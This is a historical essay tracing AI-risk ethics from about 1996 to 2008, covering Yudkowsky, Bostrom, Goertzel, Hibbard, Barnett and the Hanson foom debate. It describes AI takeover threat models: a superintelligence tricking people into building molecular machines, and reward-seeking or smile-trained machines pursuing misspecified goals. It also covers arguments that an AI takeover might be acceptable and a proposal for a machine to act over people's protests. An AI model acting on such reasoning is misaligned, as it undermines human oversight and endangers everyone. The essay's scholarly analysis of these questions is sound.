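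Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, disagreed in a comment on the 2008 post. He said that solving friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving it beforehand was unlikely to be the first to build one. He also thought that a team without a concrete design for an AI would miss important things about how to make one friendly. Another reader answered that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Both arguments have merit, and which matters more depends on how likely an AI built in a hurry is to be safe.

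A few documents from the time help to check the story. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, an appeal from late 2002, Yudkowsky asked for money to continue his work, and listed among the remaining tasks "developing as much specific Friendly AI theory as possible in advance". In a message of 9 December, which a reader of the 2008 post found, he said he wanted somebody to try enhancing human intelligence, his preferred route in 1996, and offered his old ideas to anyone with at least $100 million a year to spend. Until then, he thought, humanity was not paying enough attention, and "Moore's Law goes on ticking", meaning that computers kept getting cheaper and faster. These messages are consistent with his becoming more cautious, but they contain no sign of a sudden revelation. The reader could not tell whether the December message came before or after any such revelation.

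Yudkowsky's account probably makes the change look more sudden than it was. He wrote it six years later to teach readers to reason better, and ended it by saying that this was when his "training as a rationalist began". A single moment of insight suits that purpose better than several years of gradual doubt. But the account is hardly flattering, since he admits to a plan that might have killed everyone. He also rejected the more dramatic version, in which he had nearly destroyed the world, because he thought it would make him sound too important.

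Garfinkel complains instead that when Yudkowsky writes about his errors before 2003, he mostly explains why he took so long to see the danger of a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with ours, and says little about his mistaken forecasts. In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently expected his small team's AI to become superhuman between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". He had also expected nanotechnology by 2010. The Institute was developing a programming language, Flare, to help build the AI. The foreword to its documentation, "Earth Needs Flare", promised that Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could.

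Garfinkel says that he picked these examples because they were bad, that he had not read all of the documents in full, and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast. His point still affects how to read Yudkowsky's conversion, because Yudkowsky gave up the idea that a superintelligence would be good by default but kept the expectation that a small group with the right theory could soon build one. Someone who believes a superintelligence will probably kill everyone has much more to fear if they also expect it soon.

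### The Institute in 2004

The new caution became policy. In May 2004, the Institute sent its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004), to the SL4 list. In it, Tyler Emerson, the new executive director, said that the Institute would not start any project with a major potential for existential risk until there was proof that the net result would be positive for all of humanity. He also said that the theory of friendliness still needed a great deal of work. The Institute had confirmed two members of its future programming team, including Yudkowsky. It was trying to raise $10,000 to match donations towards his subsistence salary, and its listed donors for March and April had given about $9,000 in total.

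Yet the same bulletin includes a passage from the Institute's list of frequently asked questions that repeats the old reasoning. According to the passage, AI would probably arrive before direct links between brains and computers, so "to accelerate the singularity, one should accelerate the development of Artificial Intelligence", and to protect the Singularity one should work on Friendly AI. Emerson wrote that the theory needed to build the machine was nearly complete. He still linked to the page on small donations, and closed by offering readers a "rare opportunity for rational philanthropy", naming Alzheimer's disease and AIDS among the problems that greater intelligence would make easier. So by 2004 the Institute had promised to wait, but was raising money with a charitable argument that had begun as a case for speed.

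### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

That same month, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) set out what he wanted the machine to do. It divided Friendly AI into three problems: keeping a goal fixed while the machine rewrites its own code, choosing a goal that is nice, and specifying goals in a way that does not automatically wipe out the human species. He considered the third the hard part.

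In his first example, people press a reward button whenever the AI pleases them, and the AI's goal is reward. Once it is powerful enough, it no longer needs to please anybody, and it might fill the solar system with computer memory recording an ever larger total. In his second, the makers train an AI to make humans smile, and it may learn a goal that it can satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In both cases the AI acts as its makers intended while it is weak, and stops doing so only when it is powerful enough to find an easier way to achieve its goal. Minsky's worry of 2000 had become central to the subject.

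Yudkowsky thought that causing extinction, by contrast, required little understanding. Somebody could try out designs until one happened to improve itself, without knowing why it worked. He expected faster computers to make this blind search easier every year but not to help with friendliness at all. At nineteen, he had seen better hardware as bringing the Singularity closer. He now thought it also lowered the skill required for "wiping out the human species".

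His proposed goal starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, because he would have chosen box B had he known. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI should work out humankind's volition in this sense and act on what we would want if we knew more, could think more quickly, were "more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer maturing together.

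Several features of the proposal keep this from meaning that the machine may do whatever it likes in our name:

- It acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. This is not a majority vote, since a strong and settled preference of 10 per cent of people may outweigh a weak and confused one of 60 per cent.
- It needs much less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen. If our distant future selves would value cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, the AI should perhaps stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but should not fill our lives with them.
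- If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI does not guess. It asks a programmer, or shuts itself down.

Yudkowsky himself acknowledged the proposal's obvious danger. He would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protested, because people are bad at such extrapolation and too fond of interfering in other people's lives. He thought a superintelligence was a different case, since a genie that gives Fred exactly the fatal thing he asked for has not helped him. Under the proposal, people would have to let a machine act on their supposed true wishes over their protests, which they rightly refuse to let other people do, on the ground that the machine would be better at working out those wishes. If the machine got them wrong, people could not easily tell, because any objection might come from someone who does not yet know enough.

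### Whether his ethics changed

Most of the change in plan can be explained without a change in ethics. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careless rival's machine would certainly kill everyone. A careful team would build a safe machine but have only a 10 per cent chance of finishing first, while hurrying would raise that chance to 60 per cent. In March 1999 Yudkowsky thought it was a coin flip whether a superintelligence would be safe. On that estimate, hurrying would give humanity a 30 per cent chance of survival, compared with 10 per cent for taking care. If a hurried machine had only a 5 per cent chance of being safe, hurrying would give 3 per cent, and taking care would be better. Somebody could therefore have reversed his strategy because one probability changed, without changing his values.

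Yudkowsky's ethics changed as well. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he revised in April 2001, he still described a superintelligence that exterminated humanity as a goal that people might share. By 2004 he treated extinction as failure and spoke of defending "six billion lives and futures". His standard had moved from an ultimate good that a greater mind would discover to an improved version of what human beings wish for. This change had begun before late 2002, since *Creating Friendly AI*, an early version of which also appeared in April 2001, already judged the machine by whether people would call its behaviour friendly. He seems to have held both standards for a while without choosing between them.

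In 2004, as in 1996, Yudkowsky distrusted his own generation's answer to what is good and wanted a judge wiser than any living person to settle the question. In 1996 he had thought that any sufficiently intelligent mind could be that judge. By 2004 he thought the judge had to reason from human beings as they are, because a mind that started elsewhere would end up pursuing goals like making paperclips or smiley faces. This change in his view of morality followed directly from the change in his view of minds.

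### Other ethical starting points

Not all readers of the SL4 list shared Yudkowsky's attachment to human beings. Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, mentions one poster, Metaqualia, who argued on the list for positions less concerned with the future of human life. Goertzel, who was by then working on an AI system called Novamente, wanted a principle that would apply to the whole universe.

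He began with the principle of maximising happiness, but rejected it on its own because it might favour a universe consisting of one endless wave of bliss, with no thought or life in it. So he added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns. He conceded that this "Joyous Growth" was definitely not Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense, because human beings are far from maximally happy and, he wrote, are "basically begging to be transcended". He then added choice, so that thinking beings could decide their own destiny, even if they chose to be unhappy.

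Goertzel did not make choice absolute. Where two beings' wishes conflict, his principle sides with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth. If a person wants to go on living and a superintelligence wants the person's atoms, the superintelligence may well be able to produce more happiness and growth, so the added clause about choice may not protect the person. Goertzel was open about the dangers, which he said needed careful study with simpler AIs. He contrasted his preferred future, the "AI Buddha", with an "AI Big Brother" that would keep the peace by stopping anybody from developing dangerous technology.

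Goertzel also denied that reason could choose between such principles. Reasoning must start from premises, and he thought the choice of the most basic ones was not a rational matter. Some principles, however, might recur in many complex systems and so have a kind of natural appeal. These recurring principles are a looser version of the self-justifying goal that Yudkowsky had hoped for in 1996, and Goertzel admitted that there may be several that contradict one another.

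Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison worried about the political effects of superhuman machines. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he argued that societies have been moving towards equality, with the end of slavery in most places and the spread of democracy and universal schooling. He thought this was partly because of human social instincts and partly because people are about equally intelligent compared with what machines will become. Superhuman machines would remove the second cause. They could do every job more cheaply than people, and he thought it more likely that they would rule on behalf of a human elite than for themselves. A person can know about 200 others well, but a machine that knew everybody could predict and manipulate whole economies. This catastrophe could happen even if the machine did exactly what its owners wanted, so Yudkowsky's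 work on friendliness would not by itself prevent it.

Hibbard wanted designers to give machines one basic value, the long-term life satisfaction of all human beings. He borrowed a rule from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what arrangements people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Under this rule, the machine should put the least happy people first, as parents do with the child who needs them most. It should take more computing power only if it predicted that this would make people happier overall. To discourage the machine from letting the incurably unhappy die, Hibbard wanted it to keep counting them after death at the lowest possible level of happiness.

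Critics online had told Hibbard that a machine with such values would build huge numbers of smiling dolls, an objection very like Yudkowsky's about tiny smiley faces. Hibbard called this absurd because it assumes that people can recognise human happiness better than a superintelligent machine can. He added that machines must keep relearning what counts as a human and as an expression of happiness. His answer has the same gap as Yudkowsky's reply about the Riemann hypothesis. The critics supposed that the machine's makers had rewarded it for smiles, so it would prefer dolls even though it knew they were not people. Relearning helps only if the machine is also built to seek an accurate idea of happiness.

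Because the stakes were so high, Hibbard thought the public should decide the matter through democratic politics. He called for a broad movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines, like the campaigns for consumer safety and the environment. He also wanted international treaties and public money for the regulated projects. He rejected Joy's proposed ban because he thought outlaw projects would escape it. Many transhumanists were libertarians who would regard any such regulation as an attack on their rights, and Hibbard replied that nearly everybody accepts regulation of artillery and nuclear weapons.

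## Nick Bostrom and the argument from future lives, 1998 to 2008

When Yudkowsky compared his cause with the Red Cross in October 2000, he counted only the six billion people then alive. Nick Bostrom, who had debated Vinge's forecast on the Extropian list two years earlier, later counted everyone who might ever live, and by his figures the six billion were a tiny fraction of that total.

### Pearce and the World Transhumanist Association

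Bostrom grew up in Sweden and studied philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough 2025) describes him emailing and meeting other transhumanists in his limited spare time. In 1998 he founded the World Transhumanist Association with the British philosopher David Pearce. Most Extropians were libertarians and a few were egoists like den Otter, but Pearce was a utilitarian. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, which he put online in 1995, he argued that people should use genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient creatures. The association's 1998 declaration called for "the well-being of all sentience", including animals and artificial minds.

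So transhumanism had a utilitarian wing before 2000, but Pearce's kind of utilitarianism could not have produced the argument from future lives. He is a negative utilitarian, who gives the removal of suffering priority over the creation of happiness. A strict negative utilitarian has no reason to regret that ten trillion happy people never exist, and may even be relieved, since some of them would have suffered. Pearce wanted humanity to have descendants who could not suffer, and he did not recommend extinction. But one has to count happiness as well as suffering to treat the absence of those descendants as a loss.

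### Sagan, Parfit and Leslie

Others had counted future lives before Bostrom. In 1983 Carl Sagan, writing about nuclear war, assumed that the population would stay at about five billion, that people would live for a century, and that humanity would last ten million years, as a successful species might. That gives 100,000 successive populations and his total of 500 trillion people, so a war that killed 500 million would destroy a millionth as many lives as one that ended the species. A year later Parfit pointed out that the Earth should stay habitable for at least a billion years, which multiplies the total by a hundred on Sagan's other assumptions. Gleiberman finds an earlier utilitarian case in the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who in 1973 called it "temporally parochial" to value future generations less than our own.

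None of them was writing about AI, and Bostrom cited none of them in his papers of 2002 and 2003. He relied instead on *The End of the World* (1996) by the philosopher John Leslie. Beard and Torres credit Isaac Asimov with the first book-length factual treatment of such catastrophes, in 1979. Leslie added a philosopher's interest in probability and defended the doomsday argument, which treats you as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Being among the first hundred billion or so would be surprising if trillions are still to come, and less surprising if the species ends soon. Leslie concluded that humanity had about a 30 per cent chance of dying out within five centuries. He also listed some philosophies among the dangers, including negative utilitarianism and the view that only people already alive matter.

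Bostrom had analysed the doomsday argument in the journal *Mind* in 1999. He rejected Leslie's use of it but called Leslie's book excellent. He seems to have become interested in human extinction through a puzzle about probability rather than through Parfit's ethics. He was lodging in Parfit's house by January 2006, but he had already published both papers.

### What counts as an existential risk

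Bostrom first presented his ideas on the subject in April 2001, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. When he announced the written version in the institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he said he had given particular attention to the destructive uses of nanotechnology, but he did not mention AI.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Car theft is a personal risk that the owner can endure. Genocide is terminal for one people, and an existential risk is terminal for everyone, including future generations. A conventional world war, however horrible, is endurable because humanity could rebuild. A ten-year tyranny is also endurable, but a permanent one might not be. Bostrom argued that existential risks need separate treatment because people normally learn to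 manage dangers by trial and error, and an existential disaster would leave no chance to try again.

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes. In his definitions of them, "posthuman" describes a society of beings with far greater abilities and longer lives than ours.

- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly, by accident or design.
- In a crunch, humans survive but never become posthuman, perhaps because resources run out or a world government stops technical progress.
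- In a shriek, some people or machines become posthuman, but they realise only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value, for example because beings that spend nothing on play or pleasure outcompete the rest.

"Existential Risks" lists badly programmed superintelligence twice, as a "bang" and as a "shriek." Bostrom tried to order the bangs by probability, though only as a basis for discussion, and put it fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down. His example of the bang, a machine that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem, is essentially Minsky's, and he referred readers to Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI for more. In the shriek, the machine takes over and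 carries out the faulty goals that its makers gave it.

The first shriek he listed was a scenario in which an uploaded person improves their own mind, gets far ahead of everyone else and stops others from following. The future would then reflect "one particular egoistical upload's preferences". Den Otter's club of uploads could have led to the same outcome.

The definition refers to intelligent life from Earth, not to humans. A superintelligence that kills everybody is itself intelligent and comes from Earth, so strictly speaking it doesn't fit Bostrom's description of a bang. The outcome is an existential disaster only if the future the superintelligence makes is much poorer than the one we could have had, which is a judgement about value.

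The definition also depends on transhumanist values. If humans lived contentedly at the present level of technology for a billion years, Bostrom would class this as a type of crunch called "technological arrest". He concluded that without technology there would be no chance of avoiding existential disaster.

### What Bostrom recommended in 2002

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. A better-known rule is to choose the action with the best worst case. But extinction is possible whatever people do, so the worst case is always the same, and following that rule would give them no reason to reduce the risk.

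Maxipok also differs from maximising expected value. Suppose one policy gives a 90 per cent chance of an okay future, and another gives an 85 per cent chance of one twice as good. If disaster counts as zero, the second has the higher expected value, but the first is better under Maxipok. The rule is therefore reliable only if okay futures differ much less from one another than from disaster. Bostrom presented it as a prima facie suggestion for people acting "out of concern for humankind as a whole".

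In the first widely cited paper on existential risk, Bostrom warned about AI but also recommended developing it quickly, which was close to Yudkowsky's position in 1999. He thought bans on profitable technologies would be evaded, so he wanted people to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he called differential technological development. He counted superintelligence among the protective ones. He argued that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, but that if it came early it could advise on policy and shorten the period in which nanotechnological weapons existed without defences. He thought developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

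### Ten trillion lives a second

In 2002 Bostrom described the loss in an existential disaster as enormous but did not calculate it. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated the loss from not colonising space. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. Machines built around a single star might perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each simulated life lasts a century, 10³⁸ potential lives are lost for every century without colonisation. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom gives as about 10²⁹.

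For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, Bostrom repeated the calculation with biological humans. Ten billion people around each star would make 10²³ people, and more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost per second of delay. At that rate, a one-day delay would lose nearly six trillion potential lives for each of the 150,000 people who die each day, which explains why those deaths play no part in the rest of his argument.

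The sum depends on several assumptions. The lives have to be worth living, which Bostrom thinks likely for any civilisation able to travel between galaxies. A person's happiness has to add just as much to the total however many others are happy and however far in the future that person lives, though he thinks both conditions could be relaxed somewhat. The sum also assumes that no other species would settle the same stars if humans died out. If one would, human extinction would be a much smaller loss to the universe.

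### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom raised and rejected the conclusion that technology should progress as fast as possible. These figures appear to support that conclusion, since reaching the stars one second earlier would create more lives than any charity could save.

If a civilisation, once established, produces *v* worth of good lives a year and lasts *T* years, then a delay of *d* years loses *d* × *v*, and reducing the probability of extinction by *p* gains *p* × *T* × *v*. The two are equal when *d* = *p* × *T*. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even if *T* is only one billion, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding a delay of ten million years. Nobody can delay colonisation by that long, but people might well reduce the risk by a point. Bostrom concluded that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be priority "number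 one, two, three and four".

The yearly value *v* appears on both sides and cancels out. The figure of 10²⁹ therefore measures the stakes but doesn't affect the choice between safety and speed, which depends on how long the future lasts. With Sagan's ten million years, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 100,000 years of delay. If civilisation instead faces a 1 per cent risk of destruction every century for ever, it can expect to last about 10,000 years, and the same reduction is worth only a century. The case for safety over speed is strongest for people who think that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous time and will be secure afterwards.

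The argument is also more sensitive to discounting than Bostrom's remark about relaxing the conditions suggests. Someone who values each year 1 per cent less than the year before should accept a delay of only about one year to reduce the risk by one percentage point. Many philosophers think such discounting is wrong in ethics, and Bostrom noted that utilitarians usually reject it.

The formula does not settle how fast to develop AI, either. If other dangers carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year delay in building a superintelligence that would end them adds about one percentage point of risk. The delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from the superintelligence itself by more than that. Yudkowsky could have accepted this arithmetic in 1999 and still hurried, because he thought waiting would not make AI any safer.

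Gleiberman reads Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" as setting out two seemingly incongruent paths, speeding up technology and preventing the disasters it may cause. Bostrom's calculation puts safety first, but she is right that both paths serve the same goal, because he wanted safety for the sake of eventual colonisation. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* page, later authors typically use the phrase for the value lost by never expanding into space, whereas Bostrom's title refers to the value lost through delay.

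### What people now alive stand to gain

Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view. If nobody then alive would live to see the colonisation of space, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. He thought this would be a very large disaster, but one comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, and he saw no easy way to decide which of them a donor should tackle.

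Bostrom then supposed that some people now living might survive long enough to enjoy the cosmic future, through a Singularity or a cure for ageing. Given how badly people forecast technology, he thought it unwarranted to put the chance below 1 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of living a billion years would give someone ten million years in expectation, compared with the 40 that people can otherwise expect. This assumes that the billionth year is worth as much as the first, and Bostrom admitted that extra wealth soon stops making people much happier. But if the assumption holds, those who care only about people now living have reason to favour faster technological progress, because they need to keep those people alive until the technology arrives as well as avoid extinction.

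The two views imply very different trade-offs between delay and extinction risk. At 150,000 deaths a day, a little under 1 per cent of the people alive in 2003 died each year. For someone who counts only those people and thinks the prize is worth far more than an ordinary life, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about thirteen months. For Bostrom's total utilitarian, it would justify a delay of over ten million years.

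Bostrom had already raised this problem in his 2002 paper, where he observed that "many of us want very much not to die" and want the chance to become posthuman. If a desirable future has to include the people now living, then a perfectly smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead. By the same standard, the deaths already happening every day would be an existential disaster too. He said that whether a desirable future has to include these people was a profound problem about value, and he left it unresolved.

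Some readers therefore took his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence for more of a reversal than it was. He was working out at length what he had sketched in a few paragraphs in 2003. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who is considering a dangerous operation and will die fairly soon without it. In his simplest model with safety progress, people face a steady 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year until a successful launch almost eliminates it. Suppose that the risk of a launch killing everyone starts at 50 per cent and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Under his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, which takes a little over nine years. After that, another year of safety work would save fewer people than would die of ordinary causes during the wait.

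Someone who counts a billion years of future lives would keep waiting until another year's work cut the risk by less than one in a billion. At the same rate of progress, and if there were no other dangers, the wait would last about 170 years.

The model probably understates the best delay, even on the person-affecting view. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites amount to well under 1 per cent of people each year, less than a third of the 2.5 per cent death rate he assumes. His rate gives the correct average of 40 remaining years, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. Using real ages would lengthen the best delay.

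In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once the finished system exists and researchers can test it. He therefore suggests reaching that point quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than young, comfortable people do.

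Critics on the website LessWrong objected that existing people also care whether humanity continues. Bostrom replied that his papers of 2001, 2003 and 2013 had mostly examined the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments make decisions. He had also planned to analyse timing from the impersonal view, but set that work aside and said it "might never get done".

### Whether the future has to be human

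The effective altruist case for delaying AI takes its first step from "Astronomical Waste" and adds that AI is an existential risk which delay would reduce. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that the two steps do not fit together. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave an empty universe, but an AI that killed or overpowered humanity might go on to settle the galaxy, and its civilisation could contain as much wellbeing as ours would have. An impartial utilitarian shouldn't care which species has the good lives. Barnett concludes that advocates of delay mostly rely on an unstated preference for the human species. If they care instead about the people now alive, he thinks they should usually want faster AI, because it might cure the diseases that will otherwise kill those people.

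Under Bostrom's formula, the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good a future run by AI would be compared with one run by people. If it would be nine tenths as good, reducing the risk of a takeover by one percentage point is still worth a million years of delay. If the two futures would be equally good, reducing the risk is worth only the harm it spares people now living. If the AI's future would be better, a total utilitarian should welcome the takeover. Nobody knows how to estimate the difference, and Barnett holds that the uncertainty about which future would be better is symmetrical.

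The usual reply is that a machine that wiped out humanity would probably fill space with something worthless, like the giant calculator in Bostrom's example or Yudkowsky's tiny smiley faces. Barnett accepts that this is a utilitarian reason for delay, but finds that people rarely defend it with evidence about what AIs will want or feel. Serious discussion of whether machines could be conscious is old. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris 2022) quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who predicted in 1964 that the "civil rights of robots" might become a problem faster than anyone expected.

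The 10²⁹ lives per second in Bostrom's larger figure are simulated lives, running on computers. People who cite that figure therefore cannot answer Barnett by dismissing AI minds merely because they too run on computers. They can still doubt that an AI built to win at some task would have experiences, or pleasant ones.

Barnett's argument doesn't affect the other reasons for fearing AI. A person who doesn't want to die, or who is attached to humanity and wants it to go on, can fear AI without any theory about the value of machine minds. But neither reason supports a delay of millions of years.

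### Which came first

In 1998 Bostrom published "How Long Before Superintelligence?", which used estimates of the brain's computing power to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. The paper included no calculation of future lives. His warning about badly programmed superintelligence followed in 2001, and his calculation of future lives in 2003. This order appears to support the theory that forecasts came first and moral arguments were added later.

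Bostrom's papers fit the theory less well than the chronology of his work does. He co-founded an association with a utilitarian in the same year he made his forecast, and when he warned about AI he was already judging disasters from the standpoint of humankind as a whole. He thanked Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute and Robin Hanson from the Extropian debates for help with that paper, but also Leslie and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer. He also did not devise the argument from future lives to justify a fear of AI. In "Astronomical Waste" he never mentions AI as a danger, and he brings up the Singularity only as something that might let living people share in the future.

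The argument also went against the personal interests of transhumanists. Bostrom showed that someone who hopes to live for centuries has a strong reason to want faster technological progress, yet he told utilitarians to choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed. Someone looking for a respectable excuse to pursue his own survival would hardly have picked this conclusion, though that isn't proof of Bostrom's private motives.

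In the same year he described an AI that is asked to improve a paperclip factory's output and turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. AI was still only one of his interests. In 2005 the computing entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which funded Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Ough writes that in its first years the institute mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which covered asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology. He and his colleagues turned more of their attention to AI in the early 2010s.

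In June 2007 a blogger who described himself as a somewhat libertarian stock market speculator recommended Bostrom's paper on the argument from future lives. Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, concluded from it that, on most reasonable ethical views that are not completely selfish or very parochial, philanthropy should go mainly towards preventing the extinction of intelligent life. He added that people who had not thought carefully about why we see no aliens might overestimate how much of the universe is already occupied.

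## Ethics and AI risk on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, 2006 to 2009

In November 2006 Yudkowsky began posting on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson's group blog about errors of reasoning. He posted almost daily for more than two years, then moved to a new community site, LessWrong, in early 2009. According to LessWrong's *Article summaries*, his first essay treated rationality as a martial art of the mind that people have to train in. Many of the essays that followed had nothing to do with AI.

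He explained why in *Rationality*, a 2009 essay about what activists for different causes could share. He thought people needed a little more rationality than usual to see the point of the Singularity Institute, and after years of "bogging down" he had turned to "the job of creating rationalists". He did not expect all of them to take up his cause. He had also become less keen on telling donors that one cause was the best, as the Institute's website had done in 2002. The incoming president of an organisation Yudkowsky did not name had pointed out that this message had brought it little success, while the X-Prize Foundation did very well by telling rich people that its project was cool. Yudkowsky thought claiming to be the best only invited comparison with every other good cause.

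AI gave Yudkowsky another reason to write about mistakes. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) remarked that few people would prefer to destroy the world, since even villains need a world to profit from, so if somebody does destroy it, it will probably be by accident. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he described how his own earlier plans could have caused such an accident. He suspected that AI researchers could imagine a rival beating them more vividly than an "Oops" followed by "the thud of six billion bodies falling". One reader guessed that the blog was his new way of enhancing human intelligence, which he had wanted to do in 1996. Another reader had guessed the same thing weeks earlier and reported that Yudkowsky denied it.

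### The 2008 chapter

By June 2006 Yudkowsky had sent drafts of two papers to several mailing lists, including SL4 and the Extropians' list. He called the one on AI the new standard introduction to Friendly AI, meant to replace his book-length treatment of 2001. That paper was published as "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008).

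He opened by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. In 2001 he had argued that people wrongly expect machines to share human traits, and he now cited an experiment to support this. The psychologists Barrett and Keil found that people who said God could attend to many things at once retold stories as if God did one thing at a time. People did the same, to a lesser degree, with stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp.

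Yudkowsky also argued that people often mistakenly jump from what a machine could do to what it will do. In his example, a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but nobody concludes that the future will be full of them. He thought people make this mistake when they say that AI will wipe us out, or that it will cure diseases, because it could. The outcome depends on the machine's goal. There is no general method for predicting what an arbitrary program will do, but engineers can build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. He wanted AI researchers to do the same, and to build one particular system whose good effects they could justify in advance.

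Programmers could fail by choosing the wrong goal. Yudkowsky's example was a programmer who builds communism, or libertarianism, into a machine because he expects it to make people happy. He has programmed a means instead of an end, so the machine will keep following the system even if it makes people miserable. Programmers could also choose a good goal and fail to build it. In a well-known story, which Yudkowsky thought might be apocryphal, researchers trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, but it learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones because all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days. He thought Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train machines on happy human faces would go wrong in the same way. When Hibbard protested, Yudkowsky (2006) replied in *Two draft papers* that plenty of AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had picked on Hibbard because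 Hibbard had published his.

Yudkowsky thought there would be little time to correct such errors. He compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Each fission there set off 1.0006 further fissions on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the average had been 0.9994, a single fission would have led to about 1,700 in all before the chain died out. The physicists had slowly added layers of uranium, but the reactor's behaviour changed abruptly when the average passed one. Yudkowsky thought an AI might cross a similar line when each improvement to its code led to slightly more than one further improvement.

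The comparison shows that steady work can have a sudden result. It doesn't show what the number is for an AI, or whether it would stay above one as the easy improvements ran out, which was the gap in Good's argument too. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate the number, but he thought sharp jumps were likely and argued that planning for them was prudent anyway, since a bridge built for trucks will also carry cars.

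He then described what one of Vinge's minds, running a million times faster than ours, might do in its first week. It might work out how proteins fold, email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and pay or trick somebody into mixing the proteins. They could form crude molecular machines, which would build better ones. After that it could rearrange the solar system to suit its goal. It would not need to hate us to kill us, because "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

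Most of the reasons he gave for concern were about the survival of the species. He cited Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe but never counted future lives. He pointed out that a person who did not age would still die in an accident eventually, and that to expect to live a million years, they would need a yearly risk of death of about one in a million. In his view, humanity had been in this position since it acquired hydrogen bombs, and could not survive another million years with its present mixture of wisdom and foolishness. He suspected that our alternatives "boil down to becoming smarter or becoming extinct".

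In the chapter, Yudkowsky still argued for building a superintelligence. He called AI a possible "best hope of survival" against other dangers. He wanted it before nanotechnology, partly because nanotechnology would make enormous computers possible, and those would make a careless AI easier to build. He would neither campaign for nor oppose limits on supercomputers. He thought raising $100 million for one careful project would be vastly easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

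### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson had expressed doubts on the Extropian list in 1998 about sudden AI takeoffs. He and Yudkowsky debated them at length on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, in an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" was slang for a machine improving itself explosively.

Hanson started from the history of economic growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting, every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years under industry. Another speedup of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks, so he expected dramatic change. But he thought the growth would be spread over the whole economy, because improvements come from many firms that trade with and copy one another. Yudkowsky imagined one project growing from unimportance to world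 domination in about a week. Hanson calculated that this would require about sixty doublings, or one every three hours, and he knew of nothing in history to support it.

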